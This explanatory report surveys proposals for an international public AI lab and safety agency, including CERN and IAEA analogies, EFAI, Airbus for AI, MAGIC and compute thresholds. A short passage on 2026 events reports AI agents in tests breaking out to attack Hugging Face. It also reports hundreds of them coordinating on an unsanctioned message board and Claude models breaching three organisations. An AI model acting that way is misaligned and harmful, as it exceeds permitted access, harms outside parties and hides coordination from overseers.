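# Proposals for a global public-benefit AI lab and an international AI safety agency, and how they could be funded

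## What are the two proposed institutions, and why do people want them?

Researchers, campaigners and some heads of AI companies have proposed a global public-benefit AI lab and an international AI safety agency to manage the most capable AI. The lab would research advanced AI, and in many versions build it, under the control of several governments and for the public's benefit. The agency would set safety standards for all developers of advanced AI and check compliance. Neither exists as of late 2026.

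Both proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The frontier moves quickly, and Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) noted in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, which means both the amount of calculation and the specialised chips and data centres that perform it. Compute matters for governance because chips are physical goods whose supply chain runs through a small number of countries, so they are easier to track than software.

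The lab's name comes from one plan, *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*. Any state or firm could join the lab on equal terms, and it would stay open to merging with its rivals into a single global lab. Here, "public lab" means any internationally governed lab of this general kind, and "safety agency" means any of the proposed standard-setting and inspection bodies.

### Who builds frontier AI and who tests it

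Private companies build almost all advanced AI. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and strong Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each company tests its own models and mostly decides for itself when they are safe enough to release.

Governments have begun to test models too, through national AI safety institutes. In 2024, Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, traced the British, American, Japanese and Canadian institutes to the AI summits that Britain and South Korea had hosted. It found no single global institution responsible for promoting or researching safer AI. The national institutes have expertise but little authority. Britain's AI Security Institute can examine a model before release if the developer agrees to provide it, and can publish what it finds. It has no statutory power to demand a model, order a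 change or block a release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also works largely through agreements with companies. The European Union's AI Office has more authority because it applies a law, the AI Act, but that law covers only models that companies place on the European market.

### Four models for international bodies

Ho and his ten co-authors, who included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as academics such as Yoshua Bengio, argue for international action because AI products and their effects cross borders. Even if a government regulates its own developers well, its citizens are still exposed to accidents and misuse that begin elsewhere. A state that expects economic or military advantage from AI also has a reason to regulate lightly, especially if it suspects that its rivals will. Ho and his co-authors add that companies may not build systems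 that work in less widely spoken languages, or price them so that poorer countries can afford them.

Ho and colleagues derived eight functions from these needs and grouped them into four model institutions. The safety agency corresponds to one of these, the Advanced AI Governance Organization. It would write international standards, help governments implement them and possibly monitor compliance. Monitoring could be limited to self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement. A stricter version would follow the International Civil Aviation Organization, which checks whether national regulators apply its standards, and the strictest would send inspectors to large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. To encourage states to join, members might refuse AI imports from countries without certification, much as states close their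 airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack the aviation body's approval. Another worry is that international standard-setting may be too slow to keep up with the technology.

The lab idea draws on two of the other models. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced systems and give underserved countries access to them. It could buy access from companies or pay them to adapt their products, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, negotiates bulk contracts with drug makers, so it would not have to train anything itself. Ho and colleagues also describe a more speculative role, in which states would accept limits on their own AI programmes in exchange for access to the Collaborative's technology, and would have less reason to fear falling behind in a race because a neutral coalition had strong AI of its own. But a system capable of protecting countries against dangerous AI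 would itself be a powerful general-purpose system that could be misused, and sharing it widely would make it hard to contain. Ho and colleagues suggest that the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful ends. They also doubt whether it would be more effective than other forms of development aid, because poor infrastructure and schooling greatly limit what people can do with AI even when they have access to it.

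An AI Safety Project, the other half of the lab idea, would bring leading researchers together to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse, with ample compute and engineering support. Supporters argue that safety research is a public good, which companies tend to underfund because everyone benefits from the results. But the Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose systems most need their attention, and those companies have commercial reasons to refuse outsiders deep access to their models. A public lab that trained its own frontier models wouldn't need that access, but it would face the same containment problem as the Collaborative.

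The remaining model, a Commission on Frontier AI, fits neither proposal. It would assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. Ho and colleagues pointed out that there was much less evidence on AI than on the climate, where the panel's recent assessment had drawn on 14,000 scientific papers. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI with a similar purpose.

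The table below uses their mapping of functions to objectives and adds a last column assigning each function to the lab or the agency.

| Function | Model institution | Objectives it would serve | Objectives it might serve | Lab or agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support safety research | AI Safety Project | None | Safe development and use | Lab |
| Develop frontier AI | Frontier AI Collaborative | None | Spreading benefits; safe development and use; managing geopolitical risk | Lab |
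| Distribute and enable access | Frontier AI Collaborative | Spreading benefits | Safe development and use; managing geopolitical risk | Lab |
| Build expert consensus | Commission on Frontier AI | Spreading benefits; safe development and use | None | Neither |
| Set safety standards | Governance Organization | Harmonising regulation; safe development and use | None | Agency |
| Support implementation of standards | Governance Organization | Harmonising regulation; safe development and use | None | Agency |
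| Monitor compliance | Governance Organization | Managing geopolitical risk | Safe development and use | Agency |
| Control inputs such as compute | Governance Organization | Managing geopolitical risk | Safe development and use | Agency |

Most public-lab proposals centre on building frontier AI and researching its safety. Ho and colleagues did not give either function a plain "yes" for any objective, but they gave every agency function at least one. These untested judgements from July 2023 suggest that supporters of an agency mainly have to explain how states would come to accept it, whereas supporters of a lab first have to show that a public developer would add something that companies or a regulator could not.

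Whether a lab or an agency seems more useful depends on what one thinks AI safety lacks. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues for an agency and against a lab on the premise that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than research. People who think researchers do not yet know how to make very capable systems safe will find the lab more attractive, because inspectors can only enforce methods that exist. Some people want both, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who supported a joint research body and global governance of AI in October 2023. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a campaigning organisation, published a scheme in which one international facility would train frontier models and an agency would supervise how the facility shared them. Countries would have to agree to verifiable rules on compute before importing chips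 in large numbers.

The agency also has support from the companies it would oversee. According to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said he could imagine a worldwide treaty with enforcement mechanisms. These statements commit the companies to little, since no treaty is on offer.

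### CERN, the IAEA and the Baruch Plan

Advocates usually compare the two bodies to older ones. The main model for the lab is CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research. Twelve European states founded it by treaty in 1954 to run particle accelerators on a scale that few of them could have afforded alone. Its convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results. Member states control it through a governing council, to which each sends one scientific and one political delegate, and only public money pays for it, which keeps private interests out of its decisions. That account comes from Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, which relays an analysis by CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories that campaigns for an AI equivalent. Konrad Seifert gives a less idealistic account in an informal history that he calls a patchwork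 of inferences. He writes that the American physicist Isidor Rabi took up the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi's plans for a shared accelerator partly because the project would tie West Germany into Europe and, having no reactors, would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. If Seifert is right, governments could agree on CERN partly because it excluded the dangerous technology, whereas a public lab that trained frontier models would be working on the dangerous technology directly.

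The usual model for the safety agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. It helps countries use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors measure the material at nuclear sites and compare the results with what governments have declared. Member states control the agency through a General Conference and a 35-seat Board of Governors. The Board can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, but the agency cannot enforce compliance itself, and its safety standards take effect mainly through national law. The IAEA also has a bank of reactor fuel, mentioned less often, for countries that lose their normal supply. Ho and colleagues treat the inspections as a partial precedent for a Governance Organization and the fuel bank as a precedent for the Collaborative.

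The Baruch Plan, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations for the United States in June 1946, was far more ambitious than either. It proposed an International Atomic Development Authority, answerable to the United Nations, that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with uranium mining. The authority would also license and inspect the safer uses, and do its own research so that it always knew more than the people it inspected. The plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and disagreed about which steps should come first. The United States offered to give up its bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and destroyed first. Baruch also insisted that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of a violator, which the Soviet Union would not accept. The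 Soviet government was also building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors on its territory. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

A second weakness of the CERN analogy is that its users disagree about what it means. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) credits Marcus with first publicly suggesting a "CERN for AI", at a summit in Geneva in 2017. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, reportedly counted 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that have used the phrase. Their aims include creating a publicly funded counterweight to the commercial labs, setting up an international institute to test models, securing computing power for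 Europe, and building frontier models jointly. This tally is second-hand. It appears in a comment under *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, and the commenter said they had drafted the comment with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The count may come from Kevin Kohler's 2024 overview of the label, which GCSP's account of his work links to the institute.

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found overlapping and competing descriptions of what a "CERN for AI" would do, and distinguished five concepts. CAIRNE wants a central hub in Europe with a network of research clusters around it, publicly funded and close to industry. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European institution to build AI that people can trust. ICAIN, which Switzerland launched and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists as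 a "CERN for AI", is a decentralised network that pools compute, data and expertise from partners around the world. Only some of these would train a frontier model, and the first two institutions would be European rather than global.

Some AI researchers whom Rüland interviewed or cites in *How to lobby for large international science projects* reject the comparison with CERN. They object that physicists need one enormous machine in one place, whereas the computing power for AI research can be spread across many sites. They add that the politics of the early 1950s, which made CERN possible, have no counterpart today. The first objection applies more to a research network than to a project that trains frontier models, whose purpose may be to concentrate compute and guard the resulting models in a few places. In either case, the comparison leaves open who would govern the body and whether it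 would build frontier AI at all.

### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Events in 2026 gave people a more immediate reason to want both institutions, especially the agency. In July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision), the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in its August investigation that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. No international body had the authority to inspect either company's testing arrangements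 before or after the breaches.

The main American response so far is a voluntary White House accord with no legal force. President Trump and the heads of six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September).

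## What would a public lab do alongside the companies?

Some designs for a public lab would let private companies keep building frontier AI. Such a lab needs a purpose that the companies don't already serve, and proposals differ on what it should be. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants a European lab that would invent more trustworthy AI. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a state-backed company that would sell models in competition with the American and Chinese leaders. Chatham House has examined a lab that would only study the safety of other developers' models. In December 2026, seven European governments launched a lab project called the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*.

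| | CERN for AI | Airbus for AI | Safety research lab | EFAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Invent trustworthy general-purpose AI | Build and sell competitive models | Study and test other developers' models | Long-range research on new kinds of AI |
| Members | EU and neighbouring states, plus partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Middle powers such as Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea | Any willing states | Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland |
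| Control | A board of member countries | Undecided: a merger, a cooperative or a federation | Possibly a council with one vote per state | A non-profit company whose shareholder is a consortium of states |
| Compute | Its own chips, on one to five sites | Public supercomputers that members already pay for | Its own data centres | Hours on public machines, plus company contributions |
| Output | Open research, paid access to closed models, licences | Paid access through one shared service | Benchmarks, auditing tools, datasets | Open science and start-ups, on terms not yet settled |
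| Access to company models | Open models and voluntary risk reports | Member firms' own models and open models | Privileged access to the leading models | Its research aims do not depend on it |

### A European lab for trustworthy AI

The Centre set out its case in September 2024, after Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had called for a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, argued that Europe should not try to beat American companies by using the same methods, because those companies have more experience, better infrastructure and years of unpublished improvements. The lab would instead pursue approaches that companies neglect, running three to ten research programmes at once and dividing its compute among them. These could include combining neural networks with explicit logical rules,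 building systems whose designers can prove mathematically that they stay within set limits, and interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model. The lab would still train large general models, partly for the experience and partly for the income.

This case depends on the claim that companies take the easiest path, copy one another, and leave risky research undone. That is plausible for work that may never pay off, but less convincing for reliability in general, because a hospital or a manufacturer will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes. Even *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), which supports a multinational lab, describes reliable AI as an unmet market need, and companies can see that need too. A public lab would add most where customers cannot observe the improvement or where the benefit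 goes to someone else.

In the Centre for Future Generations' 2025 blueprint, the lab's programme directors would have wide freedom to fund teams in universities and companies, as they do at ARPA, the American defence research agency that paid for the early internet. In-house teams would take on security-sensitive projects and those that need researchers to exchange ideas quickly. Member countries would keep final control through a Member Representative Board, while two independent expert boards would give public feedback, one on the mission and the other on scaling and deployment. The Centre favours setting up the lab as a Joint Undertaking, a type of partnership that the EU treaties already provide for, so the founders would not need to negotiate a new treaty as CERN's did.

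The lab would decide what to publish based on how dangerous its models were. Juijn and colleagues would put most of the research in an open tier with ordinary security, and keep models above a risk threshold in a guarded one. The guarded tier would aim to keep out criminal syndicates and most standard operations by the best-equipped state hackers, but not an attack that those hackers' government treated as a top priority. The lab's plans would also depend on open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. If open models stay as good as closed ones, the lab would build on them and spend its money elsewhere. If they become too dangerous to release, it would train closed models itself and sell access to them. Members would share the income through a form of shareholding that favours smaller countries.

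The lab would have no right to inspect a company's models. Juijn and colleagues propose a unit that would collect reports of risks from companies and outside testers. It would be independent of regulators so that companies had less reason to withhold information, but they would still choose what to tell it.

### A company modelled on Airbus

Tan and colleagues think a research consortium has the wrong incentives. They argue that many government-funded models are hardly used because public labs lack product skills and cannot raise risk capital. Backing a private national champion has not solved the problem either. In July 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT had about 80% of the world market for consumer chatbots, while Le Chat, made by the French company Mistral, had less than 4% even in France.

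One proposal is for a "Public AI Company" modelled on Airbus, the aircraft maker that France and Germany, and later Britain and Spain, created to compete with Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. Each country would put forward an existing organisation, which could be a firm such as Mistral or Canada's Cohere, or a public lab such as Japan's RIKEN. Together they would pre-train a model, the expensive first stage in which it learns from enormous amounts of data, and sell access to it through a single interface that other software can call. Each organisation would then adapt the shared model to its own country's language and culture and run it in local data centres, much as national airlines fly Airbus planes.

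Tan and colleagues estimate that the first step, building a basic product, would take ten people three months and 100,000 hours of time on AI chips, at a cost of about $150,000. The company would begin by finding customers for existing open models and put off training its own $2 billion model. In September 2025, Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* described the team as "actively incubating the idea".

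The economic argument for a public lab is that one person's use of a model doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so the benefits to society exceed what a developer can charge for, and the market will produce too few models. But Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, so it is hard to believe that the market was producing too few frontier models. The argument works better for access and price, since a company that charges as much as customers will pay shuts out people it could have served at little extra cost. Every query still uses compute, however, which makes a frontier model less of a public good than a published discovery.

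Under the plan, the company's managers are supposed to follow customers' needs and ignore political favour, but the company would rely on governments for money, data, compute and early orders. Tan and colleagues cite Gaia-X, a European cloud project, and the battery maker Northvolt as politically driven schemes that failed commercially. To avoid the same outcome, they recommend clear milestones, a planned shutdown if the company misses them, and no permanent national quotas. Airbus, however, gave each country a settled part of the aeroplane to build, and governments may be slower to pay for an AI company that cannot promise them a share of the work.

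This design has a drawback for safety because a company that must win customers from OpenAI or DeepSeek would feel the same pressure to release models quickly. The Centre for Future Generations wants a non-profit partly to shield researchers from that pressure.

### A lab that studies other developers' models

In the version of the lab that Chatham House analysed, staff would produce tests of model robustness, tools for auditors and datasets for detecting harmful bias. They could also compare models from rival companies side by side, which no single company can do. The lab would stay out of the commercial race because it would not try to own the most capable systems.

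To do this, they would need privileged access to the newest models, their training data and records of how developers designed them. The leading companies have promised some researchers access for safety work, but Chatham House questions how much those promises will mean without regulation. Access also creates a security problem, because some tests may require an additional copy of the model, which thieves could steal.

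Chatham House also worries that large companies might capture the lab, and suggests that CERN's constitution could help prevent this. Each CERN member has one vote, decisions need a simple majority, and CERN has the legal immunities of an intergovernmental body. Its council was able to suspend Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. These rules protect CERN against a domineering member state, but they would do less against a company that could threaten to withdraw its models, because its influence would not depend on council votes.

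Such a lab would also miss some dangers, because many harms appear only when someone uses a model for a particular purpose. Chatham House warns that focusing on technical fixes could distract governments from regulation.

### What the European Union has set up

The EU's largest commitment is to infrastructure. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion from public and private sources. Mobile World Live's *EC bets big on AI with €200B investment plan* reported that this includes a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training advanced models. A second programme, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), would create a European AI Research Council. The Centre for Future Generations' *RAISE the bar submission* argued that RAISE, if designed well, could become the research hub of a CERN for AI.

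Neither programme is a lab that develops its own frontier models. France, Germany and the Commission planned to create one, the Frontier AI Initiative, and promised it would be the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world. The Centre for Future Generations welcomed the plan in *Frontier AI initiative*, which gave the first quarter of 2026 as the launch date. EFAI appears to be the delayed result. Like the planned initiative, it is a non-profit that combines public and private resources, but it has a different name and seven founding countries.

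EFAI is much smaller than the lab that Juijn and colleagues designed. The French presidency puts the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, not all of it cash. Private partners, including the American chip maker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German retail group, have committed €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The seven governments are still considering whether to provide 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. Libnanews notes that the value of those hours depends on which machines the governments offer and whether researchers can use enough of them at once. Spread evenly over a year, the hours would equal about 11,400 chips running continuously. The lab that Juijn and colleagues designed would have had 400,000 chips, about 35 times as many.

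The research programme is also different. EFAI's founders want to work on models that predict how a physical scene will change, on new training methods and simulation, and on tools that speed up scientific discovery. They do not plan to build a rival to ChatGPT. The lab would hire the researchers and choose the projects. It would operate under a consortium of states, which still has to go through each country's national procedures. The founders have not decided how to license the lab's results or models, so nobody knows how much a university or a rival company could reuse.

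EFAI is therefore a new European project, still some way from the global lab that the larger proposals describe. It also falls short of what some of the keenest supporters of a CERN for AI want. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* explains that Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, want a treaty-based research centre under public control. They had already criticised the Commission's earlier initiatives for using CERN's name without its independence and stability. EFAI has no treaty, and companies have promised much of what it needs to operate.

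The same summit in Paris produced something closer to Airbus. Eight companies, including Mistral, Siemens, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Airbus, agreed to cooperate on AI projects. Mistral and ASML will develop computing capacity for advanced models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap* reports that the companies had not settled their funding plans. Governments encouraged these projects, but the companies will own what they build.

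### Which kind of lab would be worth most?

RAND proposes to compare its five concepts of a CERN for AI using Porter's five forces, a tool managers use to judge how hard it would be to make money in an industry. It examines the rivalry between existing firms, the threats from new entrants and substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and customers. RAND's researchers suggest that the same questions can show which concept might deliver the greatest value and what coordination problems stand in its way.

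Even a rough analysis shows that the designs discussed here face different pressures. Airbus for AI would have rich rivals, and customers could use free open models instead of its product. Its best hope for customers would be governments that commit to buying in advance, because most consumers already use ChatGPT. The Centre's lab would face less pressure from customers but a great deal from suppliers, because its plan assumes about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each with two AI chips. EFAI has a chip supplier as a founding partner, which may secure hardware but also gives the supplier a say. A safety research lab has few rivals, but it would depend on the companies that own the models, and they could refuse to deal with it.

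Porter's method is limited here because it measures how much value an organisation can keep, and a public lab exists to give value away. A free safety test that every developer adopted could be very valuable but earn no money. Work that nobody can profit from may be the best reason to have a public lab. On that reasoning, the safety research lab has the best claim to public money, provided it can get access.

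### Could a public lab keep up?

A safety research lab may not have to match the companies, but the other designs depend to varying degrees on staying near the frontier. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of the *Blueprint*, Europe and other "bridge powers" (capable countries other than the United States and China) probably have, or could soon obtain, enough compute to produce frontier models within a few years. The summary adds that keeping up as the frontier moves would probably take significantly more investment.

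A public lab that bought its chips once and used them for five years would fall behind the companies, even if it started level with them, because the cost of developing a frontier model is rising quickly. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that this cost grows 3.5 times a year. It also cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to afford frontier training.

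The Centre's own plan shows how quickly such targets become outdated. In 2024 Juijn and colleagues calculated that the lab would need its 200,000 GB200s to compete with the leading companies by 2026. Google had at least 400,000 on order at the time. The EU's eight shared supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips in total, most of them older models, while Microsoft reportedly hoped to have 1.8 million by the end of 2024. Company totals exaggerate the gap somewhat, because companies use many of their chips to serve customers. Europe did not build the lab in time to test the calculation. More recently, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* estimated that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI compute.

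People who think a new public lab could compete despite starting late often point to DeepSeek. The Centre argued in early 2025 that the Chinese company's success with relatively few resources showed that new training methods had given newcomers a chance to compete. It does show that a small team with good ideas can get close to the leaders. But that chance may not last, because the leaders can adopt the same ideas and run them on more chips.

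Latecomers can make a similar argument from open models. Analysts can measure how long an open model takes to match the best closed model's test score. A short delay would be encouraging for a lab that planned to build on open models, but much weaker evidence that a public lab could train a comparable model from scratch. Tan and colleagues noted that in August 2025 the leading open models came from Meta and a Chinese hedge fund, private organisations with their own engineers and compute. Some developers also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, and a lab that relied on this would always need someone else to build the better model first. Test scores also mostly measure what a model can do, whereas the Centre's lab would aim to build models that people can trust. Finally, companies can stop releasing open models at any time.

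Hiring staff may be easier than getting chips. The *Blueprint*'s supporters say that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left their home countries years ago, and a much-cited academic may never have run a large training project. Juijn and colleagues found that 71% of AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe go on to work there, while more than 13% leave for the United States. They budget for 3,000 staff at an average cost of €500,000 a year, which is extremely high for a public body, though companies such as Google DeepMind have offered top researchers millions in equity. Researchers also want access to compute, so a lab that falls behind on chips will find it harder to recruit, whatever it pays.

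Speed could be the hardest of the three. According to Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look*, CERN's founders took almost four and a half years to get from the first public proposal to a ratified convention. If frontier costs kept growing at 3.5 times a year for that long, they would rise about 280-fold, and the founders' initial budget would be badly out of date. Existing legal forms such as the Joint Undertaking would save time, and so would the hardware. Chatham House notes that a lab can add chips in batches, whereas CERN's main accelerator took thousands of scientists and engineers a decade to design and build. But if EFAI is the Frontier AI Initiative under another name, its founders missed their date by at least eight months even with no treaty to negotiate. At the same growth rate, frontier costs would have more than doubled in that time.

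On this evidence, a public lab is unlikely to stay at the general frontier unless governments keep raising its budget about as fast as the companies raise their spending. The Centre's portfolio of neglected methods is a sensible response, since a lab that finds a better method does not have to win the existing race. The lab would still need enough compute to show that the method works at scale, and nobody knows in advance how much that will take.

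### Does AI lack the conditions that made CERN possible?

The law professor Kevin Frazier thinks a CERN for AI would probably fail for reasons beyond money, but he agrees with much of the case for a public lab. *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (Frazier 2024) argues that governments are regulating AI before they understand its risks. Frazier too expects companies to underfund research on hidden dangers. He argues that good research on risk requires money, expertise and independence, and that an international body that pooled its members' resources would have more of each than a national one.

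He disagrees with the lab's supporters about its form. Like the critics whom Rüland cites, he thinks that CERN depended on its historical moment and on a science whose researchers gather around shared machines. He therefore prefers a body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which would bring AI experts together at fixed intervals. It would cost less than a lab and wouldn't require researchers to move.

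Other accounts support his history. According to the CERN Courier, CERN's founders were mostly Western Europeans from a single discipline, and the Nobel laureates among them could enlist sympathetic diplomats. A global institute today would have to bridge very different cultures, overcome technological nationalism and resist capture by multinational companies. The rivalry between the United States and China makes all of this harder.

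One reply is that a public lab can do without the United States and China. The Centre's design and Airbus for AI both start from countries that already cooperate, and EFAI shows that seven such governments could agree on a joint project in 2026. But their agreement covers a small fraction of the compute that a frontier developer needs. A lab without the United States or China is also unlikely to ease the competition between them, and easing it is one of the main reasons for wanting a global lab.

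Frazier's alternative also leaves a gap, because a panel that assesses evidence relies on others to produce it. By his own argument, companies will not pay for much of the research that matters. Universities and public agencies carry out the studies that the climate panel summarises, and a public lab could do some of the same work for AI.

The most important reply is that a safety lab does not need to lead in capability. Frazier himself gives a good example, the American institute that crash-tests new cars. Fewer than ten engineers and scientists design and run its tests, without having to build better cars than the manufacturers. Some AI safety research works the same way. Chatham House notes that interpretability research may not require the latest models, so a lab could start with open models, at modest cost and without anyone's permission.

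The comparison fails on access, because the institute can buy any car on the market and take it apart, while a lab that pays to use a closed model cannot see its weights or training data. The lab cannot buy an unreleased model at all. Some dangers may appear only in the most capable systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in OpenAI's own tests, which an outside lab limited to public models could not have observed. Aerospace companies must share safety information by law, but Chatham House sees no equivalent duty on AI developers. A safety lab could do useful work without such a duty, but it would often be studying older models than the ones companies were testing. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* proposes that governments reach a political agreement first and let the technical work develop within it.

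## What if one international lab alone could build the most advanced AI?

An exclusive lab would be the only organisation in the world legally allowed to build AI above a set level. Its supporters worry mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at most intellectual work, and about superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Unlike EFAI or an Airbus for AI, an exclusive lab would not have to keep pace with private companies, because the law would stop them from building AI above that level.

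Ian Hogarth, an investor who later chaired Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, described an early version of this idea in the *Financial Times* in April 2023. Researchers would try to build "God-like AI" only on an "Island", a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks, and could sell a system elsewhere only after proving it safe. Six months later, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a similar organisation, established by treaty, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. An opinion article in TIME compared MAGIC to how governments treat the engineering of lethal pathogens, which they either ban or confine to very secure laboratories.

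Later designs take different routes to a single project. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, suggests in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that companies and countries merge their frontier work step by step. The most detailed scheme is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought with a draft treaty attached. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, made a joint lab one part of a wider treaty system. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) then considered how countries might govern and secure such a lab.

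| | MAGIC | Brundage | Forethought | Cass-Beggs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders may not build | Models that take more than 10²⁴ operations to train | Nothing at first; a ban might follow | Models that take more than 10²⁷ operations, unless the project approves | Systems too risky for a licensed developer |
| Members | Open to all states | A US-led group of companies and countries, eventually all countries | Nine founders, then other countries and companies | A core group, eventually all countries |
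| Control | Member states, with no voting rule yet | Wider approval for riskier decisions | Votes in proportion to shares | A political council, in the 2024 framework |
| Security | One isolated site, or a few | Secure chips and data centres before anything else | Encrypted models, split among the founders | Protocols from high-containment biology labs |
| Existing companies | Keep narrow AI, lose advanced general AI | Join and gradually pool their work | Compete for the development contract | Build lower-risk systems under licence |

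### Where the law would draw the line

MAGIC and Forethought's project would both set a limit based on the compute used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. For MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets the limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher.

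Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, it would take roughly 320 chips to reach MAGIC's limit in three months and 320,000 to reach Forethought's. If EFAI received its 100 million chip-hours a year on H100s, it would reach MAGIC's limit in about two and a half days and Forethought's in almost seven years. MAGIC's original limit would now apply to universities and small companies, while Forethought's would apply only to very large developers.

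Compute is easy to count but is an imperfect measure of danger, because better training methods let developers get the same ability from fewer operations. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower the limit over time, which would bring more people under the ban. They also describe a version with two limits. Training runs above the lower limit would face audits and reporting requirements, and governments would prohibit runs above the higher limit by default.

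Cass-Beggs and colleagues would sort systems by assessed risk instead. Governments could regulate negligible-risk systems as they liked, and developers of manageable-risk systems would need a licence that met common standards. Systems whose risk was tolerable only under tight control would be confined to the joint lab. Nobody could build anything riskier until adequate safeguards existed. Governments could look to other industries when deciding how much risk to accept. Nuclear regulators, for example, typically require the chance of severe core damage to stay below one in 10,000 a year. Sorting systems by risk addresses the danger itself, but nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for a model that doesn't exist, so a developer could always dispute its model's tier.

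Under an exception to Forethought's ban, a member could train a model above the limit if the project approved and inspectors could verify that the model would not become able to automate much of AI research. A very large model for biology might qualify. Brundage's plan would start without a legal limit, and competing with the merged project would become illegal only if governments later agreed to ban it.

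### Who could join, and whose votes would count

Hausenloy and colleagues would open membership to every country, partly because developers could move to any country outside the ban. But they would admit far fewer people to the most sensitive research, after checking candidates' expertise, conflicts of interest and security. A poorer country would therefore get a share of the benefits and some say over the treaty, but it might have no scientists at the lab.

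Forethought proposes nine founding countries. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join because the chip industry depends on their companies. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could invest later but would not be a founder, because Forethought wants to leave room for China to join. Forethought acknowledges that this group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but suspects that nothing broader is feasible.

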